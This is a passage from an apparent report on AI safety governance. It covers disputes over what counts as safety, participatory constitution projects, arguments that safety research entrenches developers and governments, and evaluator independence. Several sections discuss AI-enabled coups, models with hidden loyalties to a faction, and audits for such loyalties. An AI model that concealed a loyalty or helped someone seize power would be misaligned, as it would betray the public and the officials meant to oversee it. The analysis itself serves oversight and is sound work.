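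Governments can compel AI companies to act, but they use this power selectively. In November 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) said that Burnham had asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation. Companies could decline both the request and the offer. The US government, by contrast, ordered the suspension of one Anthropic model on national security grounds days after its release. In the same year, it punished the company for limiting what the military could do with another model. Neither action gave researchers any new data. To provide that data, a legislature would have to pass laws that require companies to disclose information or open their systems to outsiders, and apply those laws to the government's own use of AI.

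## Whose harms count as safety problems

When British and American officials dropped bias as a subject of their safety institutes' work, they took a side in an older argument about what AI safety is for. Most of the people affected by that argument had no part in it. The public supplies the conversations that companies study and lives with the consequences when a system fails, but outside elections it has almost no say in which dangers researchers investigate.

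### The narrow and broad meanings of safety

In the narrow sense, safety research tries to prevent catastrophes such as engineered pandemics or AI systems that escape human control. In the broad sense, it also covers discrimination, emotional dependence, lost jobs and surveillance. *What Is AI Safety?*, a 2025 paper, finds no consensus in practice on what counts as a safety topic. Kamala Harris, then the US vice president, took the broad view in November 2023 when she called on governments to address "the full spectrum of AI risk", including threats to individuals and communities. Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, was uneasy that even this speech tied policy so firmly to the idea of safe AI.

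The philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, who had led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, made the best-known case for the broad view in *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023). Governments were starting to fund the technical agenda, but Lazar and Nelson argued that it could not answer critical questions about AI. They wanted a sociotechnical approach, which studies a system together with the people and institutions that use it. For example, a model might pass every laboratory test and still do harm because a hospital uses it to decide who gets treatment.

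Others think the broad definition mixes up two different jobs. Mike Solana of the investment firm Founders Fund, quoted in Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, called the confusion of terms "totally absurd", because a threat to civilisation has little in common with a lack of diversity in generated pictures. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller describe a more careful objection, which is that engineers often can't turn a call for justice or inclusion into something they can build or test. Critics of the narrow view reply that a focus on remote catastrophes diverts money, talent and attention from people whom AI already harms.

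Calling a harm a safety problem has practical effects. Many developers publish safety frameworks that specify which dangers require them to add safeguards. According to Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro's *Whose Safety?*, most of these frameworks set thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but none for a model that treats racial groups unequally. NVIDIA's and Cohere's frameworks are exceptions.

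### What 69,290 papers mention

In a study published in November 2026, Silva and Oduro drew on the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argued that modern Western thought treats the white middle-class man as if he stood for all of humanity. If safety researchers thought this way, they would worry about humanity in general and leave harm to Black people to other fields. Silva and Oduro specified which results would contradict this prediction, then had language models classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025.

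Safety research grew from 34 papers in 2020 (0.5% of the total) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). Ethics research stayed between 5% and 7%, and safety overtook it in 2025. Only 11% of safety papers mentioned direct harm to people or social groups in their abstracts, compared with 78% of ethics papers.

The study's definitions partly produce that contrast. Silva and Oduro defined ethics research as research on harms that AI causes to people and groups, so a high figure for ethics was almost guaranteed. They defined safety more narrowly than the *International AI Safety Report* does, and put most papers on social bias in language models under ethics. Under their instructions, catastrophic risk on its own and general references to "harmful content" also did not count as social harms. A paper on stopping terrorists from using AI to start a pandemic could therefore be counted as mentioning no social harm.

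The exclusions probably don't explain the whole gap. Only 28 safety papers were mainly about control, deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risk, and another 422 were about simulated attacks. Counting all 450 as papers that mention social harm would raise the share of safety papers that do from 11% to at most 32%. Much of the remainder is interpretability research, which often isn't aimed at a particular harm.

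The findings on race depend less on how the study defined the two fields, because the models recorded each abstract's vocabulary separately. Of 254 papers that focused on race, only three described the racial harm in safety terms. Several of the others found that toxicity filters or alignment training worked badly for racial minorities, especially speakers of African American English. Researchers published this work as ethics, even though a filter that wrongly blocks some people's speech is a faulty safety tool by any definition.

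Silva and Oduro also cite Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, who argue that the safety movement's ideas trace back to eugenics. Counting papers can't test that claim, and the origin of a worry doesn't show whether the danger is real.

Ethics research grew from 318 papers a year to 1,213, so the counts don't show that safety research displaced it, either. But some harms get little attention in either field. Of 4,226 ethics papers, 1,778 were mainly about fairness, 58 about labour and 27 about surveillance and policing. None of the study's 39 subfields is devoted to emotional dependence, so the psychologist who wanted to study it would not clearly fit into either field.

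### Why the two fields stay apart

Shared beliefs helped determine which harms counted as safety problems. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) describes safety researchers as an "epistemic community", a group with common values and ways of producing knowledge. Many of the community's ideas come from effective altruism and longtermism, the view that influencing the far future is a moral priority. Online forums, careers advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions spread these ideas and bring in new members. The FTX Future Fund added a large amount of money in 2022.

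Ahmed and colleagues imagine a student who joins a reading group, decides to work on AI risk and takes a job at a technology company, where she keeps reading the same forums. Nobody has to bribe or censor her, much as in Holman and Bruner's model, where money expands a group of sincere researchers without changing their minds. But the AI safety community is less uniform than this may suggest. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on interviews with 17 experts, found that many saw a takeover by misaligned AI as the main threat, but opposition to such standard views was stronger than the interviewer had expected.

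Roytburg and Miller looked for a divide between safety and ethics researchers in co-authorship data. Among 4,564 authors with at least two papers on safety or ethics, 83% of co-authorship ties joined people in the same category. They also found that chains of up to five co-authorship links connected 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the labels at random. The separation is real but not extreme, and 51% of these authors had published work that matched keywords from both fields.

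Roytburg and Miller also warn that the connection between the fields depends on very few people, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest chains. But the figure was still 53% with shuffled labels, so most of the concentration comes from the general shape of the network, in which a few people have very many co-authors.

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) used a language model to score about 3,500 papers on how far they engaged with the other field and combined its ideas with their own. The model classed 95.4% as disengaged. Only 59 papers tried to connect the two fields critically, and 32 were openly hostile. Most technical papers have no reason to discuss a dispute between fields, however, so the 95.4% figure is better evidence that papers don't mention the other field than that researchers refuse to engage with it. The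 paper also found that both fields worry about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. Kasirzadeh is also affiliated with Google DeepMind.

The fields also accept different kinds of evidence, as Silva and Oduro's data show. A paper can appear in more than one row.

| Method or evidence | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated scores | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| A model's internal calculations | 37.6% | 2.2% |
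| Studies with people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Systems in use | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026) surveyed 93 experts in safety and ethics and interviewed 17 to find out why so few researchers study people. Experts from every discipline saw value in such research, but they lacked time, money and access to participants. Technical researchers tended to value it less and to work less often with other disciplines. Most of those surveyed were academics, so company interests can't directly explain all of this. Training and limited resources explain some of it, although companies could help by giving researchers access to users who agree to take part.

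### The case for putting catastrophe first

Defenders of the narrow agenda argue that extinction would kill everyone, including the people whom ethics researchers want to protect. Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, said that once we are extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". Even a small probability of extinction could justify a great deal of work. A 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 8 million expected deaths, not counting anyone who would have been born later.

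They also argue that such risks need advocates because there are no victims yet. Someone who loses a job to biased software can complain, sue or vote, but nobody has died in an AI takeover, and future generations can't lobby. Companies and politicians tend to respond to harms that people have already seen, so the first money for such a danger will probably come from a small group with unusual beliefs. Silva and Oduro's counts give this argument some support. These conferences had 28 papers on the most catastrophic subjects and 1,778 on fairness, so research on catastrophe is hardly displacing research on fairness there.

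Many people who aren't specialists also worry about severe risks. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from May 2023, 61% of Americans said that AI could threaten civilisation. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi later tested the distraction argument by showing different headlines about AI to 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about existential threats made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern throughout. The experiment shows that people can hold both worries at once, though it didn't test whether a funder with a fixed budget can pay for work on both.

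The public weighs some risks differently than AI experts do. The Pew Research Center reported in 2025 that 56% of American adults were very or extremely concerned about AI causing job losses, compared with 25% of AI experts. For biased decisions, the figure was 55% in both groups.

The case for studying catastrophe is strong, but that doesn't mean this research should get most of the money or be the only work called "safety". A project's value depends on how much it reduces the danger, and nobody can measure that for extinction. A disaster short of extinction would also hit some people harder than others. A pandemic, for instance, kills more people where hospitals are poor, so researchers studying how to prepare for one still have to decide whose protection comes first. And much of what companies publish as safety research, such as work on human feedback, improves today's products as well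 as addressing future dangers, so the risk of extinction can't justify all of it.

### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

AI companies have sometimes asked the public how their models should behave. The most thorough published attempt began in 2023, when Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, invited Americans to write rules for a chatbot. The two organizations used Constitutional AI, a variant of RLHF in which a model, rather than a person, compares two answers and picks the one that better fits a principle from a written list, called a constitution.

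Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe the process:

1. A survey company recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population by age, gender, income and region. It could not match them by race. The team admitted only people who had recently read about and discussed generative AI, because others had been confused in trials.
2. Participants voted on short statements about how the AI should behave, starting from 21 examples that the team supplied. After 30 votes, they could add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements, and 275 remained after moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and anything irrelevant or infeasible.
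3. Software divided the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns, then scored each statement by multiplying the shares of the two groups that agreed with it.
4. The team kept the highest-scoring statements until it had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution, then merged and reworded them as instructions.

The scoring required more than a majority, although the legal paper *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls this a kind of majority rule. Suppose 90% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller one agreed with a statement. About 72% of all participants would have agreed, since the larger group was nearly twice the size of the other, but the score would be only 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, below the cut-off of 0.723. A statement would reach the cut-off if about 85% of each group agreed with it.

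This protected the smaller group, but it also removed the most contested questions. One rejected statement put the common good before individual rights, and another put individual liberty before collective welfare. Huang and colleagues also left the model to resolve conflicts between accepted principles. The public therefore settled the questions on which it already agreed, and the developer and its model kept the hardest choices.

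About half the ideas in the public's constitution overlapped with Anthropic's. The public put more weight on objectivity and on serving people with disabilities. The team then trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions. The models performed about equally well in language and mathematics, but the public's model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test. When someone asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other model refused to answer.

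Anthropic's own account, *Collective Constitutional AI*, describes the difference in bias as clear but small. The team had no direct way to measure whether a model obeyed its constitution, and according to *C3AI* (2025), nobody had yet investigated how closely such a model follows a particular principle. Anthropic also doubted that its team could have trained the models without close help from the method's inventors, so a community group that wanted to repeat the experiment would need expert help as well as a list of rules.

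Anthropic still made the final decision about Claude's constitution. Its employees had chosen the one Claude used at the time, and the public's version remained an experiment. The company later added one principle from the public's version, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, the document now in use, states that it is the final authority on the company's vision for Claude.

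### OpenAI's democratic grants

In *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), OpenAI's nonprofit parent offered ten $100,000 grants for teams to design and test democratic processes for deciding what rules AI should follow. Each team had to involve at least 500 people and publish its findings, but the results were not binding. OpenAI suggested questions, such as when an assistant should offer emotional support, but also let teams write their own. It limited the grants to how models behave, although it acknowledged that a democratic process could also address AI's economic impact and who benefits from it.

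The grant program drew nearly 1,000 applicants from 113 countries, and a committee of OpenAI employees and outside experts chose the ten winners. According to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), many teams found that people's opinions changed often, sometimes from day to day. Some found that people recruited online were unusually optimistic about AI. A team in the Philippines struggled because speech-recognition software worked poorly in local languages. Another team and its US participants produced guidelines, including some on vaccine information, that more than 72% of Democrats, Republicans and independents supported.

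OpenAI then formed a "Collective Alignment" team to build public input into its models. *Collective alignment* (OpenAI, 2025) reports a survey of more than 1,000 people worldwide about the company's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Respondents largely agreed with the document, and OpenAI made some changes where they did not. This gave the public more influence over a product than most consultations do, but OpenAI still wrote the document and decided which changes to adopt.

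### A say over research priorities

Neither company asked the public what its researchers should study. A participant could vote for a more honest chatbot, but not for a larger budget to study dependence or for outside access to the company's records. Even OpenAI's question about emotional support would lead to a rule about what ChatGPT should say to a lonely user, not a study of what happens to that user over the following year. People also can't ask for a rule against a harm that nobody has discovered.

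Medicine offers a model for involving the public earlier. In Britain, the James Lind Alliance brings patients, carers and clinicians together to agree on the most important unanswered questions about a condition. In 2015, Sally Crowe and colleagues compared these priorities with British clinical trials. Drugs made up 18% of the treatments the groups wanted studied, 37% of those in publicly or charitably funded trials and 86% of those in commercial trials. Commercial trials were furthest from the groups' priorities, but the other trials also differed from them considerably.

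A similar exercise for AI could bring together heavy chatbot users, workers whose employers use AI to manage them, and researchers who know what is feasible. Organised groups would also help, because they often know of specific harms that a random sample of citizens would miss. In November 2023 Lazar helped organise a meeting of safety and ethics researchers at Stanford. The McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, one of its hosts, described community advocacy groups as "a notable omission" from much work on AI safety.

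Such a panel could also make poor choices. Its members might neglect an unfamiliar danger that specialists have good reason to fear. And if opinions change as quickly as OpenAI's teams found, a ranking from one weekend would be a weak basis for a ten-year programme. A funder could reduce both problems by reserving only part of its budget for the panel's questions and repeating the exercise every few years. But it would have to commit the money before seeing the panel's list, because otherwise it could fund only the questions it already liked.

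## Whether safety research can entrench the powerful

Even if a panel of patients, workers and chatbot users chose excellent research questions, the answers might still help whoever is best placed to use them. Entrenchment is a lasting increase in an actor's power that makes it harder to constrain or replace that actor. Critics have suggested that safety research could entrench AI developers and governments by making AI more obedient, calming opposition to it, justifying rules that small rivals can't afford to follow, or letting developers choose the measures others use to judge them.

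### Obedient AI in place of people who can refuse

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report for the research group Forethought, examined how a few people, or even one, could use advanced AI to seize power. They had in mind AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyberattack. They thought heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects were the likeliest to try, and that it could happen even in an established democracy. Their subject was coups, but their reasoning also supports an argument against alignment research:

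1. Anyone who wants to seize or abuse power needs soldiers, officials and other staff, and enough of them may refuse.
2. AI will be able to do much of their work.
3. Alignment research makes AI do what its controller wants.
4. A few people will control the most capable AI.

If all this is true, successful alignment research removes a check on those few people.

AI could make a plot easier to carry out by replacing only some of the people it needs. Suppose a plot needs 20 commanders and officials, and each has a 90% chance of cooperating. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 cooperate is 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or 12%. If AI does the work of 15 of them, only five people need to cooperate, and the chance rises to 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or 59%.

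Real soldiers don't decide independently, though, and their refusal has been an unreliable check on power. A coup in Moscow collapsed in August 1991, partly because an elite unit would not storm the Russian parliament. But Chinese troops cleared the protesters from Tiananmen Square in June 1989, even though at least one general refused to lead his men there. If armies usually obey, AI would take away less protection than the argument suggests. It would still take away some, because plotters can't be sure beforehand who will refuse.

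The claim that AI can replace these people is more convincing for civil servants than for soldiers. Software can write orders, search records and plan an operation, but holding a city would also take a great many drones or robots. A leader could therefore do without reluctant civil servants well before reluctant infantry, so the argument raises more concern about abuse of office than about a military takeover.

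The best objection is that a developer can align a model to refuse orders to help with an illegitimate seizure of power. Davidson and colleagues themselves recommend that AI projects write and enforce rules against misuse. However, refusals restrain a developer's customers better than the developer, which can retrain the model to remove them. A powerful customer may also demand their removal, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic's limits on military use. And someone has to decide what counts as illegitimate. During a disputed election, both candidates may claim to be giving lawful orders, and a model that sided with one of them would be exercising its own power or its developer's.

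Rules against misuse help even less when a model has a hidden loyalty, meaning that it favours one person or group and conceals this from everyone else. A ministry's AI might secretly serve an executive at the company that trained it, and the officials who enforce the rules would have no reason to suspect this. Safety research is part of the remedy here. Davidson and colleagues want developers to audit their systems for secret loyalties, and auditors can practise finding them on AuditBench, the set of deliberately flawed models.

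Competition may prevent a few people from controlling the most capable AI. Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers share frontier systems with several parties, and that governments buy AI for critical work from more than one supplier. If a legislature and the courts have AI as good as the president's, they may notice a plot to seize power in time to stop it. But competition among companies does little to restrain a president who already commands the army and can buy from all of them.

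Defenders of alignment research can reply that an AI nobody can direct does not constrain anyone. A soldier who refuses to fire on a crowd shares some of the crowd's values, but a misaligned system that ignores the same order might do something worse. Unreliable AI could deter a cautious plotter, but a reckless one might go ahead anyway, and would have to push aside the people who could have kept the AI under control. This is a good reason to continue alignment research, but researchers should still consider whose instructions the AI will follow.

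### Findings that calm opposition

Deepak P. (2024), in *AI Safety*, worried that safety work could give exploitative AI "a veneer of safety". Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, made a more specific charge. They argued that evaluations and alignment techniques can direct officials' attention away from legal requirements and towards voluntary standards that the industry controls. Put as premises, the worry is that:

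1. Officials, customers or the public resist some uses of AI because they doubt it is safe.
2. Safety findings weaken their resistance.
3. People think the findings cover more than they do.
4. Once an AI system is in use, it is hard to remove.

For example, a hospital might test a diagnostic model on 300 patients' records and find no dangerous errors. A model that made dangerous errors in 1% of cases would still have about a 5% chance of passing that test, since 0.99<sup>300</sup> is 0.049. In a region with 100,000 patients a year, the result doesn't firmly rule out 1,000 dangerous errors a year. A press release saying the model made no dangerous errors in testing would be accurate, but far more reassuring than the test justifies.

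Doubts about safety explain only some of the resistance to AI. Many people also fear that AI will eliminate jobs, and a more accurate model might eliminate more. Companies have also released popular products before anyone had proved them safe, so a lack of reassuring research might not have stopped them.

Safety findings don't always reassure people, either. OpenAI's study of ChatGPT linked very heavy use to signs of dependence, and METR called Anthropic's evidence on misalignment far from adequate. Research can therefore increase resistance if someone publishes it. A company that can publish its good results and withhold its bad ones is much more likely to calm opposition than an outside researcher who publishes both.

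The argument depends most on the gap between what a finding shows and what people conclude from it. Yew and Judge do not claim that safety techniques protect no one. If a model is as safe as people think, good research ought to lower resistance. Researchers could measure the gap by giving officials a company's safety report, asking them which dangers the company had ruled out, and comparing their answers with the tests it had run.

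Some AI systems are easy to remove. OpenAI, for example, took only days to withdraw an update that made ChatGPT flatter users. But a hospital that has dismissed half its radiologists can't get them back that quickly, so mistaken reassurance about a system does the most damage where an organisation has given up its alternatives to that system.

### Rules that rivals can't afford

The economist George Stigler wrote that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), which quotes him, adds that this doesn't make all regulation futile. It also cites the philosopher Thomas Metcalf's reasons for thinking AI regulation is especially prone to this kind of capture: the technology changes fast, companies know more about it than regulators do, and a few companies hold most of the resources.

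The argument that safety research raises barriers to competition runs as follows:

1. Safety rules cost small developers more, relative to their size.
2. Developers that keep their models closed for safety's sake deprive rivals of something to build on.
3. Large developers influence the rules.
4. Safety research supplies the justification for both the rules and the secrecy.

A fixed cost is a heavier burden on a small company than on a large one. Suppose a law required every developer to pay $2 million a year for an independent audit. That would be about 0.003% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its recent rate of sales, but 10% of the revenue of a start-up that brings in $20 million. Lawmakers can avoid this by exempting small firms. If the law applied only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, the start-up would pay nothing, and the rule would, if anything, help it compete.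 California's SB 1047, a failed 2024 bill, covered only the largest companies, and the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, points out that large parts of the industry fought it hard.

Loose rules, like strict ones, can favour large firms. A critic writing for Tech Policy Press objected to a European provision on using sensitive data to train AI. The critic argued that small companies would struggle to document what counted as "appropriate" safeguards, while dominant ones would in effect get permission to process such data on a vast scale. A large company can pay lawyers to interpret a vague word, so its advantage here comes from the vagueness of the rule.

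The effect of a safety rule also depends on which firms it covers. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) analyses a game in which a regulator sets a minimum safety standard, a developer builds a general-purpose model, and a specialist firm adapts it to a particular use. In this game, a weak standard for the specialist alone can make the final product less safe than no standard, possibly because the developer leaves more of the safety work to a firm that has to do it anyway. Suitable standards for both firms improved safety and performance. A developer that asks governments to regulate only the uses of AI could therefore be moving costs onto smaller firms without making anyone safer.

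Closed models disadvantage rivals and researchers, but open-weight models carry their own risks. Anyone can train away their safeguards, and the developer can't recall the files once people have copied them. Openness doesn't always weaken the powerful, either. Yew and Judge describe how companies use open releases to seek exemptions from regulation and to control how other firms build on their technology.

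*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on companies' influence. It lists 27 patterns by which companies influence or evade regulation, grouped into direct influence on policy, conflicts of interest, market power, evasion of the law, and influence over knowledge and public debate. The patterns include lobbying, setting standards through industry groups, and "ethics washing", which means posing as a guardian of safety or ethics without doing much about it. The researchers found 249 instances of these patterns in 100 news articles.

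Of the 249 instances, 79 came from articles that experts had shared with one another. Seven experts met weekly for ten months to discuss news about AI regulation, and the team randomly sampled 25 of the 100 articles they had collected. The other 170 instances came from Reuters articles. The team searched Google News for coverage around three international AI summits and the negotiations over the EU's AI Act, and found 24,629 results. They kept only the Reuters articles, narrowed these to 181 by title, and sampled 75.

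Two people read each article separately. They recorded the same patterns for 21 articles, agreed on at least one pattern for another 44, and agreed on none for the remaining 35. They then discussed their differences until they agreed, dropping any pattern that one of them still thought lacked evidence. This is a reasonable way to settle hard cases, but the low initial agreement suggests that another team might well have reached a different total.

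Lobbying appeared in 40% of the experts' articles and 3% of the Reuters ones. The experts had chosen stories they found relevant, while a short news report may leave out any lobbying behind the events it covers. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs or whether these patterns changed any law, but their 249 instances are a useful catalogue of what to look for.

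One finding in the catalogue counts against the barriers argument. The most common justification, found in 16 of the 100 articles, was that regulation stifles innovation, and complaints about red tape appeared in 15. Companies would have less reason to complain if they expected safety rules to hurt their rivals more than themselves. A company could still oppose an expensive rule and help write a cheap one. But this study gives much stronger support to the claim that companies resist rules than to the claim that they use safety rules against competitors.

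Governments probably don't need safety research to justify regulating AI, since they were regulating dangerous products long before anyone studied it. Without the research, their rules would probably be vaguer, which suits firms with large legal departments. Research can also make compliance cheaper. For example, a small developer that downloads AuditBench doesn't have to pay for its own set of flawed models. Safety research is most likely to raise barriers when it produces a requirement that only a large company can meet.

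### Developers who choose their own measure

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a way to limit its own industry. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

To calculate perplexity, a developer takes a text the model has not trained on and records the probability, p, that the model gave to each word that actually came next. (In practice, models predict pieces of words.) For N words, the formula is:

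perplexity = (1/p<sub>1</sub> × 1/p<sub>2</sub> × … × 1/p<sub>N</sub>)<sup>1/N</sup>

If a model gave four successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is the fourth root of 2 × 4 × 4 × 8 = 256, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely words. Developers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called loss, and lower is better. GPT-3.5's loss was about 0.99, while that of OpenAI's latest models is below 0.8, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). Pachocki wanted developers to agree on limits and not cross them until they understood and could monitor their models better.

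Eight days later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how far AI may exceed people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, but developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. They argued that cautious companies would otherwise fall behind, and said OpenAI had paused training its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost".

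Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, pointed out that the proposal left out where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, and what would happen to a company that did not. The Canadian commentator Stephen Downes was blunter, calling the proposal a fancy way of "saying there are no limits" in his short note *People must remain in control of the future*.

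Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He praised OpenAI for sharing its data and published Anthropic's own loss curve. He considered loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. Loss measures a model after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text, so it misses what the model later learns through reinforcement learning, such as how to solve problems and write code.

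oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of his article, gives the other two objections. Companies could shift the number by changing how they train or test a model. And a limit on loss would push them to rely more on reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. The summary also lists some of the figures behind Kaplan's case. In the table, a higher score on the capability index means a more capable model.

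| Model | Developer | Loss after pretraining | Capability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | Nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Anthropic | Nearly the same | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | Nearly the same | 140 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | OpenAI | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 0.876 | 137 |

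A limit set at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Each company also measures loss with its own software, so outsiders can compare how fast two companies' loss curves fall but not the loss values themselves.

The exchange is a good test of a more general argument:

1. Officials and the public need a measure to tell when AI has become too capable.
2. Developers have the data and expertise, so they propose the measure.
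3. They choose one that suits them.
4. Once others adopt it, it is hard to replace.

A government could make companies pay for the harm they cause without measuring how capable their AI systems are. Liability works well for faulty appliances, but it would come too late if a catastrophe left nobody to sue.

Organisations other than developers also fund measures of AI. State institutes already use Cybench, a cyberattack test that Coefficient Giving paid for. Outsiders can run such a test on any product with a public interface, but they need the developer's help to measure the loss of an unreleased model. They also need it to check the figures in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes to track how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates computing power. Anthropic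 says it will let evaluators from several organisations verify such figures, but its redactions to METR's study suggest that evaluators who can verify a figure may not be free to publish the evidence for it.

The evidence that developers choose measures to suit themselves is mixed. Mowshowitz noted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, while its models improved greatly through later training. A limit on loss would have missed nearly all of that progress. But OpenAI's pretraining has improved quickly since GPT-5.3, so a limit might well restrict the company now. Publishing the scores also gave competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position. Kaplan's objection doesn't obviously favour his company either, since a loss limit would also have missed the progress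 from Claude 3.5 to 3.7.

Rivals have good reason to criticize each other's measures, as Kaplan did within a fortnight, but less reason to point out an omission that suits them all. The measures in this exchange concern how capable AI is, how closely people can monitor it and how fast it speeds up research. None would detect a rise in the number of people who depend emotionally on a chatbot. This omission is understandable in a plan to avoid losing control of AI, but if governments adopted these as the main measures of safety, researchers would have one more reason not to study dependence.

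Nobody has yet adopted perplexity as a binding limit, and Pachocki wanted to combine it with other measurements, so lock-in remains a prediction. Developers have also used the risk of lock-in to argue against legislation. Yew and Judge quote a 2024 letter in which Dario Amodei gave the "nascency" of AI evaluation as a reason not to legislate too prescriptively too early. He may have been right that a law could lock in a bad test. But if lawmakers have to wait for evaluation to mature while companies already use it to set voluntary limits, companies will keep choosing the tests.

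### One method, published or kept

Suppose a company invents a way to make a model follow 9,999 out of 10,000 instructions from whoever runs it. The method works as well for a secret police force as for a hospital. The company can publish the method or keep it to itself.

| Argument | If the company publishes | If it keeps the method | Premises that carry the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obedience | Every ruler can have dependable AI, and so can every opposition party | The company and its chosen customers have the most dependable AI | AI can replace people who might refuse, and it obeys illegitimate orders |
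| Reassurance | Outsiders can check the failure rate | Outsiders have to trust the company's figure | People take "follows its operator" to mean "safe for everyone" |
| Barriers | Small rivals get the method free | A law that demands such reliability leaves one supplier | The rules require something that rivals can't obtain or afford |
| Standard-setting | Others can devise harder tests | The company decides what counts as following an instruction | Outsiders can neither run the measure nor replace it |

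If a company publishes a safety method, the method largely stops being a barrier to rivals, unless it needs more computing power than small firms can buy. Publication also makes it much harder for the company to control the standard. A government that wanted the same effect without publication could make the company license the method to rivals at a reasonable price.

Publishing a safety method does much less to prevent entrenchment when the method makes AI more obedient. Publication stops one company from having a great advantage over others, but a president who commands an army would still gain more from the method than the citizens who might resist him. His soldiers and officials could download it too, but he would need fewer of them because obedient AI could do their work. The method would also work on open-weight models, so a criminal gang could have dependable AI that no developer could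 switch off.

A different choice of operator would help. The method could make a model follow a rule that certain orders need approval from both a minister and a judge, and follow it more faithfully than many officials would. The research doesn't determine whether the model obeys one person or several who can check one another. The obedience argument is strong only where one person can make that choice alone.

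Evidence that an AI system reliably follows its operator can falsely reassure people, whether or not the method behind it is published. A debt collector's chatbot might fail to follow only 1 in 10,000 of the company's instructions. Publishing the method would let researchers confirm that rate, but the chatbot would still press a frightened debtor as hard as the company wants whenever it followed instructions to do so.

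The company might also give the method to outside evaluators without publishing it. The evaluators could check the failure rate and search for hidden loyalties, while rivals and criminals would learn little. But the evaluators would have to be free to report that the method was serving the wrong people, and the company would have to have no power to replace them if they did.

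## Independent evaluators and ways to pay for research at arm's length

Few outside evaluators have that much freedom today, because developers usually set the terms.

An evaluator is independent of a developer to the extent that its work would be the same whether or not the developer welcomed the results. "Work" includes the questions it asks as well as the answers it gives. Independence can fail along five lines:

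- income, if the evaluator would lose money by displeasing the developer or its shareholders;
- careers, if its staff used to work for the developer or hope to;
- access, if the developer can refuse to let it back in;
- control of publication, if the developer can remove, delay or soften findings;
- shared outlook, if both sides hold the same beliefs about which dangers matter.

A shared outlook can limit what evaluators test even when nobody pressures them. An evaluator could be fearless and well funded and still never test for emotional dependence on chatbots, because nobody it respects considers that a safety problem. A shared outlook also makes second opinions less useful. Suppose two evaluators each have a 20% chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss it 4% of the time. If they think so alike that they always make the same mistakes, the second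 evaluator adds nothing, and both will miss it 20% of the time.

The United Nations tried to limit this problem when it set up its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025. No more than two of the 40 members may share a nationality or an affiliation. Members must also disclose their financial, professional and personal interests, though disclosure does not remove a member's ties to a developer.

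### What Transluce, METR and Redwood depend on

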